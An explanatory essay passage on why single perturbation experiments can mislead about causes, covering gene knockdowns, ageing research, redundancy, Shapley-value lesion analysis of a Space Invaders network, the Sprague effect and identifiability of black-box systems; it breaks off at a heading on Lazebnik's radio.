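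Measuring X and Y in unmodified purple and ordinary rats shows why the purple ones are purple, provided the researchers already know that X and Y are the chemicals that matter. Two strains probably differ in the levels of many chemicals, and without earlier experiments nobody would know which two to measure. If the purple rats have 100 of X and 10 of Y, they are purple because of X, and if the figures are reversed, because of Y. In some strains the colour would have no single cause. A rat with 25 of each has 625 units of pigment, and returning either chemical to 10 would reduce the pigment to 250, so the rat is purple only because both are raised.

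### Product, "or" and "and"

The example depends on how X and Y combine. One of Wentworth's readers thought it would be clearer if X and Y each made the pigment in a separate reaction. Wentworth replied that this would change the example, because a rat with plenty of Y would then be purple whatever happened to X, an arrangement engineers call an or-gate. The amount of pigment depends on the amount of X multiplied by the amount of Y when the two react with each other but most of both stays unreacted. If nearly all of the scarcer chemical reacted, the amount of pigment would depend on that chemical alone. That would be an and-gate, because a rat would need plenty of both X and Y to be purple.

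The two tests work much better on gates. If a rat is purple when either chemical exceeds 50, cutting X to 1 leaves strain B purple, which correctly rules out X as the cause. If a rat instead needs more than 50 of both, neither strain would be purple to begin with, and raising X alone would not turn an ordinary rat purple.

If each chemical has its own fixed threshold, X can pass both tests only if the purple strain has more X than ordinary rats. Under an "or" rule, cutting X removes the purple strain's colour only if its Y is below the threshold, so the colour must have come from high X. Under an "and" rule, extra X colours ordinary rats only if X was all they lacked, so the purple strain must have gained it. The tests can mislead when the amount of X a rat needs depends on how much Y it has. An experimenter has to vary both chemicals to find out whether it does.

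### Perturbations that are too weak

A weak perturbation leads to the opposite mistake. Cutting X by 40% leaves 600 units of pigment in both strains, and every rat stays purple. A researcher who stopped there would conclude that X does not contribute to the colour, even in strain A, where high X causes it. Repeating the experiment with a thousand more rats would give the same result.

Biologists run this risk whenever they weaken a gene without removing it. Most animals carry two copies of each gene, and losing one roughly halves the amount of that gene's protein. RNA interference, which misled the researchers who studied MELK, also leaves some of the gene's product behind. According to *Establishing RNAi for basic research and pest control*, a practical guide for insect researchers, it is hard to get the messenger RNA below 10 to 20% of its normal level, and most genes tolerate a loss of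 50%.

In 1981 the geneticists Kacser and Burns offered an explanation for this tolerance. Many enzymes work in chains, each one altering the product of the one before, and what matters to the cell is the flux, or the rate at which material gets through the whole chain. Kacser and Burns showed that under certain plausible assumptions the flux hardly depends on the activity of any single enzyme. In the simplest version, the reactions are reversible and no enzyme is near its maximum speed. The flux is then proportional to

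1 / (1/e₁ + 1/e₂ + … + 1/eₙ)

where e₁ to eₙ are the activities of the n enzymes. Each enzyme acts like a resistance in an electrical circuit, and doubling one resistance out of ten makes little difference to the current. The table shows what happens in a chain of ten equally active enzymes when an experimenter weakens one of them.

| Remaining activity of one enzyme | Flux through the chain |
|---|---|
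| 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 91% |
| 25% | 77% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0% | 0% |

If the animal looks normal whenever the flux is at least half its usual value, an experimenter can remove 90% of the enzyme and see no change, even though removing all of it would stop the chain. Kacser and Burns used this reasoning to explain why most mutations that disable a gene are recessive, meaning they have a visible effect only when both copies are faulty.

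Their assumptions do not always hold. Grossniklaus, Madhusudhan and Nanjundiah (1996), in *Nonlinear Enzyme Kinetics Can Lead to High Metabolic Flux Control Coefficients*, point out that when an enzyme's speed is not proportional to the amount of material it receives, the flux can depend heavily on that one enzyme. Some genes do show an effect at half strength. In fruit flies, losing one copy of a gene for part of the ribosome, which makes the cell's proteins, changes the fly's appearance. An experimenter therefore cannot assume that a 50% reduction is harmless or that it is harmful.

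Experiments on the bacterium *E. coli* show how often a weak perturbation misses a gene that matters. In *Morphological and Transcriptional Responses to CRISPRi Knockdown of Essential Genes*, Silvis and colleagues (2021) weakened genes with CRISPR interference, a version of CRISPR that does not cut the gene. They grew strains with different weakened genes together and counted how many times each strain doubled compared with controls. Even when switched off, the system leaked and slightly weakened its target. At this low level, 152 of 282 strains with a weakened essential gene grew significantly worse than the controls. The other 130 strains (46%) showed no significant growth defect, even though the bacterium cannot grow without the genes weakened in them. The measurements were highly reproducible, so most of those 130 genes would probably have looked dispensable in a repeat as well.

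Stronger perturbations can also miss an effect. *A simplified strategy for titrating gene expression reveals new relationships*, another study of bacteria, scored growth from 0 (death) to 1 (normal). The guides the researchers expected to have the largest effect reduced growth to 0.62 on average. For 18 genes, however, no full-strength guide reduced it below 0.75, although earlier work had found 12 of the 18 to be essential. The researchers retested five of those 12 with a separate growth measurement and still found little or no effect.

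When a screen covers thousands of genes, its negative results are hard to interpret. *Genome-wide phenotypic RNAi screen in the Drosophila wing* reports that targeting 7,267 genes in fruit flies, 66% of those it analysed, neither killed the flies nor visibly changed their wings. It warns that 15 to 40% of the fly lines in RNAi collections may not work at all. In a random sample of 64 lines, the reduction in the targeted gene's messenger RNA ranged from 10% to 95%, and only an estimated 38% of the lines cut the messenger RNA to less than a quarter of its normal level. Some of the 7,267 genes surely have no role in the wing, but the screen cannot distinguish them from genes that were not weakened enough to have a visible effect.

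Measuring how much of the gene's product is left is a useful precaution, but it does not show how much the cell needs. The measurement can also mislead, because a cell may respond to the loss by transcribing the gene more often. The guide for insect researchers describes a developmental gene whose suppression affected the animals very strongly, although the standard test found no strong change in its messenger RNA.

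Deleting a gene entirely leaves no residual activity, but it can still fail to reveal the gene's role if another part of the system can take over its function.

### What can change an outcome and what did

Wentworth generalizes from the rats by distinguishing a system's structure from its state. The structure is which quantities affect which, and by what rule. The state is the level of each quantity in a particular case. "Pigment is X × Y, and rats are purple above 500" describes the structure, and "these rats have 10 of X and 100 of Y" describes the state. Wentworth argues that experiments are good at revealing structure, but that observation is the better way to find out the state.

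A causal claim can be about structure or state. "X can turn rats purple" is about structure, and it is true of all the rats in the example. "These rats are purple because of their high X" is also about state, and it is false of strain B. Under Woodward's definition, both X and Y are causes of colour, since intervening on either can change it. The mistake is to infer that something caused an outcome from the fact that it can change that outcome.

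In philosophy, *Intervention and Experiment* disputes the common view that researchers must intervene to uncover causal structure, citing studies without intervention from across the sciences. Boyd and Matthiessen (2023), in *Observations, Experiments, and Arguments for Epistemic Superiority in Scientific Methodology*, reject any general ranking of experiment above observation. Someone with hundreds of naturally varying strains of rat could plot their colour against X and Y and find the boundary at X × Y = 500 without modifying a single animal. But if a third chemical happened to rise and fall with X, someone reading the plot might credit X with that chemical's effect. Changing X on purpose would expose the mistake, so intervention still has an advantage here, even if it is not strictly necessary.

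### Ageing

Another reader asked what real case had prompted the essay, and could not think of one in which a scientist would overlook such an obvious measurement. Wentworth had been reading *The Biology of Aging*, whose author repeatedly says that the gold standard in ageing research is to show that adding X accelerates ageing and removing X slows it. Wentworth replied that many manipulations do lengthen or shorten an animal's life, but that it is often unclear whether X changes much during normal ageing.

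That standard is still influential. In *Hallmarks of aging*, López-Otín, Blasco and colleagues (2023) list twelve processes that they think drive ageing. To qualify, a process must appear as animals age, making it worse must speed up ageing, and, "most decisively", treating it must slow or reverse ageing. The first criterion requires the kind of observation Wentworth asks for. But a quantity can rise with age without rising enough to matter, and research on mitochondria shows how hard it is to tell whether it has risen enough.

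Mitochondria supply most of a cell's energy and have their own DNA, which collects mutations over a lifetime. To test whether these mutations cause ageing, researchers bred "mutator" mice, whose enzyme for copying mitochondrial DNA cannot correct its own errors. Mice with two copies of the faulty gene aged early and lived about half as long as normal. The experiment tested whether the mutations are sufficient to cause ageing, much like raising X in ordinary rats, so it supported the theory less strongly than it seemed to.

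In 2007 a more sensitive method made it possible to count the mutations. *New Findings Contradict Aging/Mitochondrial DNA Mutation Theory*, a summary from a US government health institute, reports that mice with two faulty copies had about 2,500 times as many mutations as normal mice. Mice with one faulty copy had about 500 times as many, but they showed no signs of early ageing and lived as long as normal mice. Normal mice therefore seemed unable to accumulate enough mutations to cause ageing. A commentary, *Mitochondrial DNA mutations and aging* (2007), called this a "dramatic turnaround" that apparently ruled out a causal role for the mutations in normal ageing.

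Later work has reopened the question. Sanchez-Contreras and Kennedy (2022), in *The Complicated Nature of Somatic mtDNA Mutations in Aging*, point out that the 2007 count covered only point mutations, which change a single letter of the DNA. Large deletions were far more common in mice with two faulty copies than in mice with one, and they might be what shortens life. Mice with one faulty copy are not entirely healthy either. They live as long as others but lose muscle function and use less oxygen as they age. (Sanchez-Contreras and Kennedy also describe the number of point mutations as nearly identical in the two kinds of mutator mouse, which does not fit the figures of 500 and 2,500. They agree that both kinds had more than 100 times the normal number.)

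The measurement is also harder to interpret because each cell has a threshold. A cell has dozens to thousands of copies of its mitochondrial DNA, and it usually works normally until about 60 to 90% of them carry a harmful mutation. Suppose that 1% of the copies in a piece of tissue carry the mutation. If every cell has 1%, all of them are far below the threshold. But if one cell in 80 has 80% and the rest have none, the average is also 1%, and that one cell may fail. Researchers can distinguish these cases only by measuring individual cells. Mutations do spread within single cells and their descendants, so a low average for the whole tissue is weaker evidence against harm than it seems.

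Sanchez-Contreras and Kennedy make Wentworth's point about all mutator animals. These animals have more mutations than normal, so experiments on them can show that a high load produces something like ageing, but not that the normal load does. If the normal load does contribute to ageing, lowering it should slow ageing. Researchers tried to lower it in two strains of fruit fly by altering the copying enzyme in a way that makes a related bacterial enzyme more accurate. The flies lived no longer, but they had as many mutations as before, so the experiment did not test whether fewer mutations would slow ageing.

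Even a treatment that works may not show why animals age. Suppose a young mouse has a grip strength of 100 and an old one has 70. A drug that adds 10 at both ages raises these figures to 110 and 80. The old mouse is stronger, but the difference between the ages is still 30, so the drug has not slowed the decline. *Beyond the hallmarks of aging* (2025) calls this a baseline effect and contrasts it with a rate effect, which slows the decline. An experimenter who treats only old animals cannot tell the two effects apart.

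The review examined the studies that López-Otín and colleagues had cited as causal evidence. For eleven of the twelve hallmarks, more than half of the measured traits came from designs that could not distinguish a baseline effect from a slower decline, mostly because they included no treated young animals. Studies included treated young animals for 602 traits, and the treatment also affected the young animals for 436 of these (72%). The review takes this as evidence that baseline effects predominate. That is reasonable as a warning, but a trait that improves in young animals may improve even more in old ones, so the 72% may include some traits whose decline the treatment also slowed.

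### What a series of doses adds

One of Wentworth's readers suggested that a more careful experiment could replace the measurement. If the researchers tried a range of doses of X, they would find that some rats are purple even when X is low, which would reveal Y.

Geneticists can now run such experiments on a large scale. In *Titrating gene expression using libraries of systematically attenuated CRISPR guide RNAs*, Jost, Santos and colleagues (2020) reduced the expression of human genes by different amounts. They added mismatches to CRISPR interference guides so that the guides bound their target genes less tightly. Their first library contained about 120,000 guides against 2,449 genes that affect cell growth, and 87% of the sets of guides included at least two of intermediate strength. For 25 essential genes, they also measured the activity of other genes in single cells. The cells' behaviour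 changed sharply once expression of the target gene fell below a threshold, which differed from gene to gene.

A series like this corrects the mistake of concluding from a weak perturbation that X doesn't matter. In the rat example, cuts of 20% and 40% leave the rats purple, but a cut of 60% does not, so X matters. The series also shows how much X the rats can spare. Recording single cells is important too, because if each cell switches abruptly but at a slightly different dose, the average over all cells will look like a gradual decline.

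Testing more doses can also reveal a curve that rises and then falls. Dokwal, Brown and colleagues (2025) write in *Considering Metabolic Context in Enzyme Evolution and Design* that cells usually make more of a metabolic enzyme than they need, but that making protein uses resources and too much of some enzymes is toxic. Growth may therefore be best at an intermediate level. An experimenter who tested only one level on each side of the peak might find equal growth and conclude that the enzyme has no effect.

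However, even with a full series of doses, researchers may not be able to tell which strain of rat they have. Biologists usually describe a reduction as a percentage of the normal level in the same cells or animals. If a fraction f of the original X remains, strain A has 100f × 10 units of pigment and strain B has 10f × 100, both equal to 1,000f. The two strains therefore give identical curves and lose their colour at the same point, when half of the X is gone. Testing more doses, or measuring the pigment exactly instead of judging the colour by eye, would not help to tell them apart.

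The curves differ if the researchers know the absolute amount of X at each dose. Strain A stops being purple when X falls to 50, and strain B when it falls to 5. Dividing the threshold of 500 by these figures gives the level of Y, which is 10 in strain A and 100 in strain B. Wentworth accepts that this could work but calls it a very indirect and probably error-prone way to discover that Y is high. The method relies on knowing the product rule and the threshold, and if a third chemical also affected the pigment, the researchers would mistake its effect for Y's. They would also have to measure X, and if they can do that in the modified rats, they can do it in the unmodified ones and compare the result with the ordinary level.

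The most useful single dose would return X to 10, its ordinary level, because this directly tests whether the extra X is responsible, which cutting X to 1 does not. Strain A would lose its colour. Strain B would stay purple, but its X is already at 10, so there would be nothing to change.

A dose-response curve also holds only for the levels the other variables had when it was measured. Dokwal and colleagues describe two neighbouring enzymes in *E. coli*, dihydrofolate reductase and thymidylate synthase, which share some raw materials. The antibiotic trimethoprim blocks dihydrofolate reductase, which slows the bacteria's growth. Mutations that disable thymidylate synthase partly make up for this. The harm done by a given dose of trimethoprim therefore depends on how active thymidylate synthase is, and an experiment that varied only the dose would not reveal this.

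Researchers have to vary two components together to discover such a dependence, measuring the outcome for each combination. Testing ten levels of one gene takes ten measurements, but testing every combination of ten levels for two genes takes a hundred. Jost and colleagues' later, more compact library covers 2,405 genes, which form about 2.9 million pairs.

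## Components that single perturbations overlook

An experimenter may see no change even after removing a part completely, because another part can do the same work. Suppose two pumps, A and B, keep a cellar dry, and either could do so alone. The cellar stays dry if someone unplugs only one pump, but floods if they unplug both. Someone who tests the pumps one at a time will conclude that neither matters, however often they repeat the tests.

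Brains have what engineers call redundancy. In primates, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus can each trigger saccades, the eyes' quick jumps from one point to another. *Methods matter*, a guide to lesion techniques, reports that permanent damage to either region disrupts saccades only temporarily, whereas damage to both causes lasting trouble. Vision shows a similar pattern. *Using perturbations to identify the brain circuits underlying active vision* describes how Mohler and Wurtz damaged the superior colliculus in monkeys, which could still detect spots of light afterwards. Monkeys without part of the primary visual cortex missed spots at first but could see them again after a month or two. Monkeys with both lesions were blind in the part of the visual field where the lesions' effects overlapped.

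### Overdetermination and backups

Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when it has two causes that would each have been enough. Such cases are awkward for the counterfactual theory of causation, which David Lewis set out in 1973. Its simplest form counts something as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Unplugging pump A tests this, and the cellar stays dry, so A doesn't count as a cause. Neither does B, by the same test, which leaves the dry cellar unexplained. Lewis set symmetrical cases like this aside because he had no firm opinion about the right answer.

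The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl later changed the test to let the investigator first put other parts into a chosen state. With B off, the cellar stays dry only if A runs, so A counts as a cause, and the same argument applies to B. Woodward's definition gives the same answer, since it requires a cause to make a difference only in some circumstances. Hana Chockler and Halpern added a degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that must change before the outcome depends on the part in question. Each of two redundant pumps has a responsibility of 1/2, and each of five has 1/5.

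A backup, unlike a redundant partner, runs only when the other component fails. Suppose B has a float switch and starts only when the water rises. As long as A works, B never runs, and A alone keeps the cellar dry. Removing either pump still changes nothing and removing both floods the cellar, so an experimenter who records only whether the cellar is dry cannot tell this arrangement from the earlier one. Philosophers call this backup arrangement preemption. To recognise it, the experimenter has to check whether B runs while A is in place, just as someone had to measure unmodified animals to learn why Wentworth's rats were purple.

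### The Shapley value

Experimenters who remove parts in combination need a way to turn many results into one figure for each part. They often use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Imagine that every part is missing and that someone puts them back one at a time in a random order. Each part gets credit for the change in performance at the moment it joins. Its Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders:

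γᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(Sᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Sᵢ)]

Here n is the number of parts, Sᵢ is the set of parts that joined before part i, and v is the system's performance when only the parts in brackets are working. The sum runs over all n! orders.

The two pumps can be added in two orders. Whichever is added first changes the cellar from flooded (0) to dry (1), and the other then adds nothing. Each pump's Shapley value is therefore (1 + 0)/2, or one half, whereas removing it alone suggested that it contributed zero.

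Interchangeable parts get equal values, and a part that never makes a difference gets zero. The values add up to the performance of the whole system minus its performance with every part removed. The losses from single removals need not add up to this difference, as the table shows.

| System | Loss from removing A alone | Loss from removing B alone | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
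| Either pump is enough | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both pumps are needed | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only A is connected | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The Shapley value cannot distinguish pumps that duplicate each other from pumps that depend on each other, because each pump gets one half in both cases. An interaction term separates the cases by taking the contribution of the pair and subtracting what each pump contributes when the other is off. It is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 if either pump is enough, and 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 if both are needed. But neither measure distinguishes a backup from the main pump, so a backup that has never run gets the same Shapley value of one half as the pump that does all the pumping.

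### A network that plays Space Invaders

A study of a simulated microprocessor had already cast doubt on removing parts one at a time. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) compared single and combined removals in a system where they could cut any connection exactly. They used a program that imitates evolution to produce a small neural network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. The network has 51 connections and 19 artificial neurons, of which twelve receive a compressed version of the screen and six others each stand for an action. It scored 337 on average, against 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human. It played poorly, but it was using what it had learned, since its score fell to 175 when the researchers fed it noise instead of the game and to 129 when they shuffled the strengths of its connections.

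The researchers first removed every neuron and every connection one at a time, and played 512 rounds of 16 games after each removal. Two of the input neurons, numbered −1 and −9, seemed to matter most. Removing neuron 0 made little difference, but the most damaging connection to remove was the one from neuron 0 to itself. This is strange, because removing neuron 0 also removes that connection, along with ten others.

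Fakhar and Hilgetag then removed parts in combination. They drew 1,000 random orders for the neurons and 1,000 for the connections, which gave about 70,000 different sets of missing parts. They then estimated the Shapley values from the scores. Neuron 0 now ranked first. Its self-connection had a high positive value, and the connection from input neuron −4 to neuron 0 had a large negative one.

The two connections have opposite effects on neuron 0, which stands for "no action". Input from neuron −4 excites it, and its self-connection inhibits it. Without the self-connection, neuron 0 overpowered the other actions, so the player stayed still and scored badly.

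| What the researchers removed | Effect on play |
|---|---|
| The self-connection of neuron 0 | Much worse |
| The connection from −4 to 0 | Little change |
| Both of these connections | Little change |
| Neuron 0 with all 11 of its connections | Little change |

Calculating Shapley values for these two connections alone gives the right signs. The network scores 1 if it plays normally and 0 if it freezes, and it plays normally with neither connection. Adding the self-connection first changes nothing, but adding it after the input from −4 raises the score from 0 to 1, so its Shapley value is +1/2. Adding the input first lowers the score from 1 to 0, while adding it after the self-connection changes nothing, so its value is −1/2. Someone who removed connections one at a time would conclude that the self-connection is essential and the input has no effect, and would miss that the network needs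 the self-connection only because of the input.

This mechanism explains the values of the two connections better than it explains why neuron 0 ranked first. Removing the neuron removes both connections at once, which the table shows does little harm. The neuron's high value must therefore come from networks in which other neurons were also missing, and Fakhar and Hilgetag do not work out what it did in those networks.

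As a check on the single removals, they also measured how much each one disturbed the correlations between the neurons' activities. The removals that disturbed these correlations most also lowered the score most, which would have reassured a researcher who had only the single removals. But the disturbance was unrelated to the Shapley values. The disturbance and the drop in score agreed because both were measured in networks with one part missing, and neither could reveal an interaction that appears only when two parts are missing.

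### A second lesion that restores a function

The network's recovery after a second cut resembles a result that the neuroscientist James Sprague published in 1966. He removed the visual cortex on one side of a cat's brain, and the cat stopped turning towards objects on the opposite side. He then removed the superior colliculus on the undamaged side of the brain, and the cat turned towards those objects again. The first operation alone suggests that the cat needs the missing cortex to turn towards those objects, and exact repeats would have supported this conclusion, but the second operation shows that the cat can still do this without it.

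The Sprague effect also undermines the double dissociation, a standard argument in the study of brain damage. If damage to region *i* impairs reading but not speech, and damage to region *j* impairs speech but not reading, researchers often conclude that each region serves its own function independently. Fakhar and Hilgetag point out that this argument relies on damaging one region at a time. If damaging *j* as well would restore reading, then *i* does not simply supply the ability to read.

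Researchers first explained the effect by supposing that the two colliculi inhibit each other. Losing the cortex on one side would weaken the colliculus on that side, the other colliculus would suppress it further, and removing the stronger one would end that suppression. Several findings fit this explanation. *Seeing without a Scene*, a review of how the brain directs vision, reports that cutting the bundle of fibres between the colliculi also restored turning. After the cortical lesion, the colliculus on the damaged side was less active than normal and the other was more active, and cooling the overactive one led to recovery.

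Ibotenic acid, which kills neurons but spares fibres passing through, gave a different result. When researchers used it on the same colliculus instead of removing it as Sprague had, the cats did not recover. Sprague's surgery had also cut fibres that run through this colliculus from the substantia nigra, a structure deeper in the brain, and cross over to inhibit the colliculus on the other side. *Seeing without a Scene* credits the recovery to the loss of those fibres. The surgery was therefore a fat-handed intervention, because it removed the colliculus and also cut a passing pathway, and cutting the pathway restored the function. The cooling result is harder to fit into this account, unless the cold blocked the passing fibres as well as silencing the neurons.

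Even the more general idea, that recovery comes from freeing the weakened colliculus from inhibition, met with contrary evidence. The substantia nigra on the damaged side also strongly inhibits that colliculus, yet destroying its neurons with ibotenic acid did not help. But *Disinhibition of the superior colliculus restores orienting* reports a direct test that supported the idea. *Cortical Visual Impairment in Childhood* describes an adult with a midbrain tumour who ignored things on the left until damage to a superior colliculus corrected this, and attributes the recovery to a different mechanism, reduced activity in part of the thalamus. One patient is not enough to decide between these explanations, and the result in cats is much better established than any of them.

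### Genes whose relatives take over

In the research on MELK, deleting the gene exposed the off-target effects of RNA interference. For the zebrafish gene *egfl7*, which helps blood vessels form, the mutation gave the misleading answer. When earlier researchers blocked the gene with a morpholino, a synthetic molecule that stops cells from making protein from a particular messenger RNA, the embryos developed badly deformed vessels. Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns*, instead mutated the gene so it could encode only a short fragment of the protein. Fewer than 5% of the mutants had brain haemorrhages, and the fish otherwise looked normal and grew into fertile adults.

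The morpholino passed the test for off-target effects that the RNAs against MELK failed. Rossi and colleagues tested it on the offspring of parents with one mutant copy each, a quarter of which should inherit two mutant copies. If the vessel defects were off-target effects, they should have been as common in these mutants as in their siblings. In one experiment the researchers picked out 32 embryos with defects, of which about 8 should then have been mutants, but only 3 were. At half the dose, 1 of 42 embryos with defects was a mutant, as were 8 of 10 that looked normal. The morpholino therefore did most of its harm in embryos that still had a working copy of the gene, as it should if it acts through that gene.

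CRISPR interference, which lowered the gene's messenger RNA by about 60%, also damaged the vessels. The mutants therefore seemed to have some protection the other embryos lacked. When Rossi and colleagues compared more than 6,000 proteins in mutant and normal embryos, only one, Emilin3a, differed significantly. It shares an important segment with the missing protein and was more than five times as abundant in the mutants. Embryos that had received the morpholino showed no such rise, and giving them messenger RNA for emilins restored circulation in a significant proportion. Rossi and colleagues think other genes probably help too.

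El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues (2019), in *Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation*, studied six genes in zebrafish and four in mouse cells. They found that faulty messenger RNA, which cells recognise and destroy, triggers this response. When they disabled the machinery that destroys it, the compensation disappeared or weakened. When they injected normal embryos with RNA that breaks down quickly, related genes became more active. The lack of protein could not have been the trigger, because supplying normal messenger RNA did not stop the related genes from becoming more active.

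This led to the prediction that a cell would not compensate if an experimenter removed the whole gene, or the stretch of DNA that switches it on, because the cell would then make no faulty messenger RNA. El-Brolosy and colleagues made such deletions, and most of the related genes they tracked stayed at or near their normal levels. Fish without any *egfl7* had marked vessel defects, although their emilin genes were still slightly more active than normal. Two mutations can therefore eliminate the same protein but affect the animal differently. The mutation with the milder effect fails Woodward's third condition, because it affects the blood vessels through the genes it activates as well as through the loss of the protein.

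Like the backup pump, emilin3a rises only when a fish has a faulty copy of *egfl7*, so a normal fish can owe its healthy vessels to *egfl7* even though a mutant does well without it. *Signatures of nonsense-mediated mRNA decay but no evidence for transcriptional adaptation* reports that wild yeast destroys faulty messenger RNA without activating related genes. Yet *Genetic compensation* (El-Brolosy and Stainier, 2017) traces the first report of compensation for a deleted gene to yeast in 1969, so compensation probably has several mechanisms. Compensation triggered by faulty messenger RNA does not rescue the original claim about MELK, because cancer cells also grew normally when CRISPR interference lowered MELK without producing any faulty messenger RNA.

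### Sudden and permanent silencing

Compensation takes time, so suddenly silencing a region and testing the animal at once may avoid it. But *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) found that this method can lead to the opposite mistake, making a region seem more important than it is.

Otchy and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, usually 700 milliseconds apart. Each rat developed its own precise sequence of paw movements. Earlier work had shown that rats could still do this 5 to 10 days after surgeons removed their motor cortex. But when the researchers injected a small part of the motor cortex of five trained rats with muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, the rats performed very badly. The researchers later removed the motor cortex of one of the five, and its skill was unaffected 10 days after the operation. Stimulating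 the motor cortex with light also disrupted the movements of five other rats.

Neuroscientists usually explain such a conflict by saying that the brain learns to compensate after a permanent lesion, so sudden silencing gives the truer answer. Otchy and colleagues chose skills for which they could rule out relearning. The rats did not practise between the operation and the test, and they still used their old movements afterwards. A rat that had relearned the task with another part of its brain would probably have used new movements.

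In zebra finches, a brain region called Nif sends signals to another, HVC, which controls the timing of the song. The researchers destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds, and when the birds began singing again two days later, they sang almost exactly as before. Five other birds received the drug muscimol in Nif, and within about 20 minutes they were singing something like the babble of young birds. An injection slightly higher, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the drug had not simply leaked into HVC.

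The researchers then destroyed Nif on one side in awake birds while recording from HVC. They destroyed more than 80% of it in only 4 of 11 birds, and their main results come from those four. Activity in HVC dropped at once. The birds sang again after about 75 minutes on average, and some of these songs were badly degraded. The songs were back to normal by the second day, and the pattern of activity in HVC was back to normal by the third. Across the birds, the more of Nif the researchers destroyed, the more HVC changed immediately afterwards.

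In a computer model of HVC, removing the input from Nif left many neurons below their firing threshold, and the simulated song slowed down or broke off. It recovered if the neurons gradually became easier to excite. The real birds also sang more slowly and broke off more often at first. Otchy and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms might explain the recovery. They call Nif's role in adult song "permissive", meaning that HVC needs Nif's activity at that moment but gets no essential information about the song from it, as it would from an "instructive" region. With only the muscimol result, a researcher could easily have concluded that Nif stores part of the song.

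The rats are weaker evidence because nobody knew which circuits controlled their movements, so nobody could record those circuits recovering. Permanent lesions can also mislead. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* points out that they may cause other regions to degenerate, and that an animal may recover either because the damaged region was never directly involved or because another region has taken over. In the monkeys without visual cortex, researchers also damaged the superior colliculus and learned that it had largely taken over. In the finches, they learned what had happened by recording from HVC.

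### The limits of combined perturbation

A system with N parts has 2ᴺ combinations of working and missing parts. The Space Invaders network has 524,288 combinations for its 19 neurons and about 2.3 million billion for its 51 connections. Fakhar and Hilgetag could test only a sample, but this is less of a problem than it might seem. In a random order, each of two interchangeable parts comes before the other half the time. If nothing else affected the score, 1,000 random orders would estimate a Shapley value of one half with a standard error of only about 0.016, regardless of how many other parts there were.

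Interactions are harder to estimate. Fakhar and Hilgetag used only 100 orders for each calculation when they examined pairs of connections, and they searched for cases like the Sprague effect only among interactions more than two standard deviations from the average. They acknowledge that this cut-off was arbitrary and directly influenced how many cases they found. Nobody can make thousands of combined lesions in living animals, so Fakhar and Hilgetag suggest using computer models of brains to predict which few combinations would be worth testing.

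The values also depend on how the experimenter divides up the system, so a component's value can change even when the component doesn't. If the experimenter lists pump B as a motor and a hose, both of which it needs to work, the Shapley value of pump A rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the motor and the hose get 1/6 each. If B consists of two small pumps, each enough on its own, and the experimenter lists them separately, A's value falls to 1/3.

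How a part is silenced also matters. Fakhar and Hilgetag set connections to zero, but they mention that one could instead inject noise, which removes the information a part sends while keeping the part active. The two methods could give opposite results for a region with a permissive role. If HVC needs Nif only to keep HVC neurons excitable, noise of the right strength might have spared the finches' song.

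Finally, a Shapley value is mostly an average over damaged systems. In a random order of 19 neurons, a given neuron has a 1 in 19 chance of joining last. Only that case compares the intact network with one that lacks this neuron alone. The other 18/19 of the average comes from networks that already lack other neurons, often most of them. Neuron 0 can therefore rank first even if the intact network plays about as well without it. Its rank shows that it can matter a great deal in a damaged network, which is of little use for learning what it contributes to an ordinary game. Damaged states do occur in people with brain damage, and researchers have calculated Shapley values from the lesions of stroke patients. But strokes tend to damage areas that share a blood supply, so many of the combinations that the formula requires rarely or never occur in patients.

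## Why complex black-box systems admit several explanations

Even removing every combination of parts from a system would show only how well each damaged version performs. Several explanations of what the parts do may fit those results. The problem is most obvious with a black box, a system whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose workings are not. Examining the workings helps, but less than one might expect.

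### Two designs for a staircase lamp

Many staircases have a switch at the top and another at the bottom, and flipping either one changes the lamp. If 1 means that a switch is up or the lamp is on, and 0 means down or off, the lamp is on when exactly one switch is up. Engineers call this rule XOR, short for "exclusive or". Suppose a sealed electronic controller follows it. At least two designs would work:

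- Design P has one gate that detects whether at least one switch is up (OR) and another that detects whether both are up (AND). The lamp is on if the OR gate is on and the AND gate is off.
- Design Q has one gate that detects "A up, B down" and another that detects "B up, A down". The lamp is on if either gate is on.

| Switch A | Switch B | Lamp | P: OR gate | P: AND gate | Q: "A up, B down" | Q: "B up, A down" |
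|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who only flips the switches and watches the lamp sees the first three columns. These are the same for designs P and Q, so the likelihood ratio between the two is 1.

An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one of the kind sought that fits the available observations and interventions. Identifiability therefore depends on the question. An electrician can identify the rule by trying the four switch settings, but can't find out which gates are in the box by flipping the switches, however many times. Identifiability also depends on the available tests. With the box open and both switches up, a meter would show that both gates are on in P and off in Q. The electrician could also force the first gate in each design to stay on. With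 both switches up, the lamp would then light in Q but not in P.

An experimenter may miss the right explanation because there are too few observations, a problem that more data solves. Someone who never tried both switches up at once could not tell XOR from OR. A box with n switches has 2ⁿ settings. Each untested setting doubles the number of rules that fit the results, so ten untested settings leave 1,024 possible rules.

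Another obstacle, as with designs P and Q, is that several internal arrangements can behave alike. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to measure or change something inside the box.

Even then, a part's role may depend on the rest of the system. In design P, disabling the AND gate makes no difference unless both switches are up. An experimenter who tests it with one switch up will conclude that it does nothing, and another who tests it with both up will conclude that its job is to turn the lamp off. In another device, the same gate might open a door. To find out what the gate does in general, someone has to test it in different settings and notice that its output is on exactly when both inputs are on.

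### Lazebnik's radio

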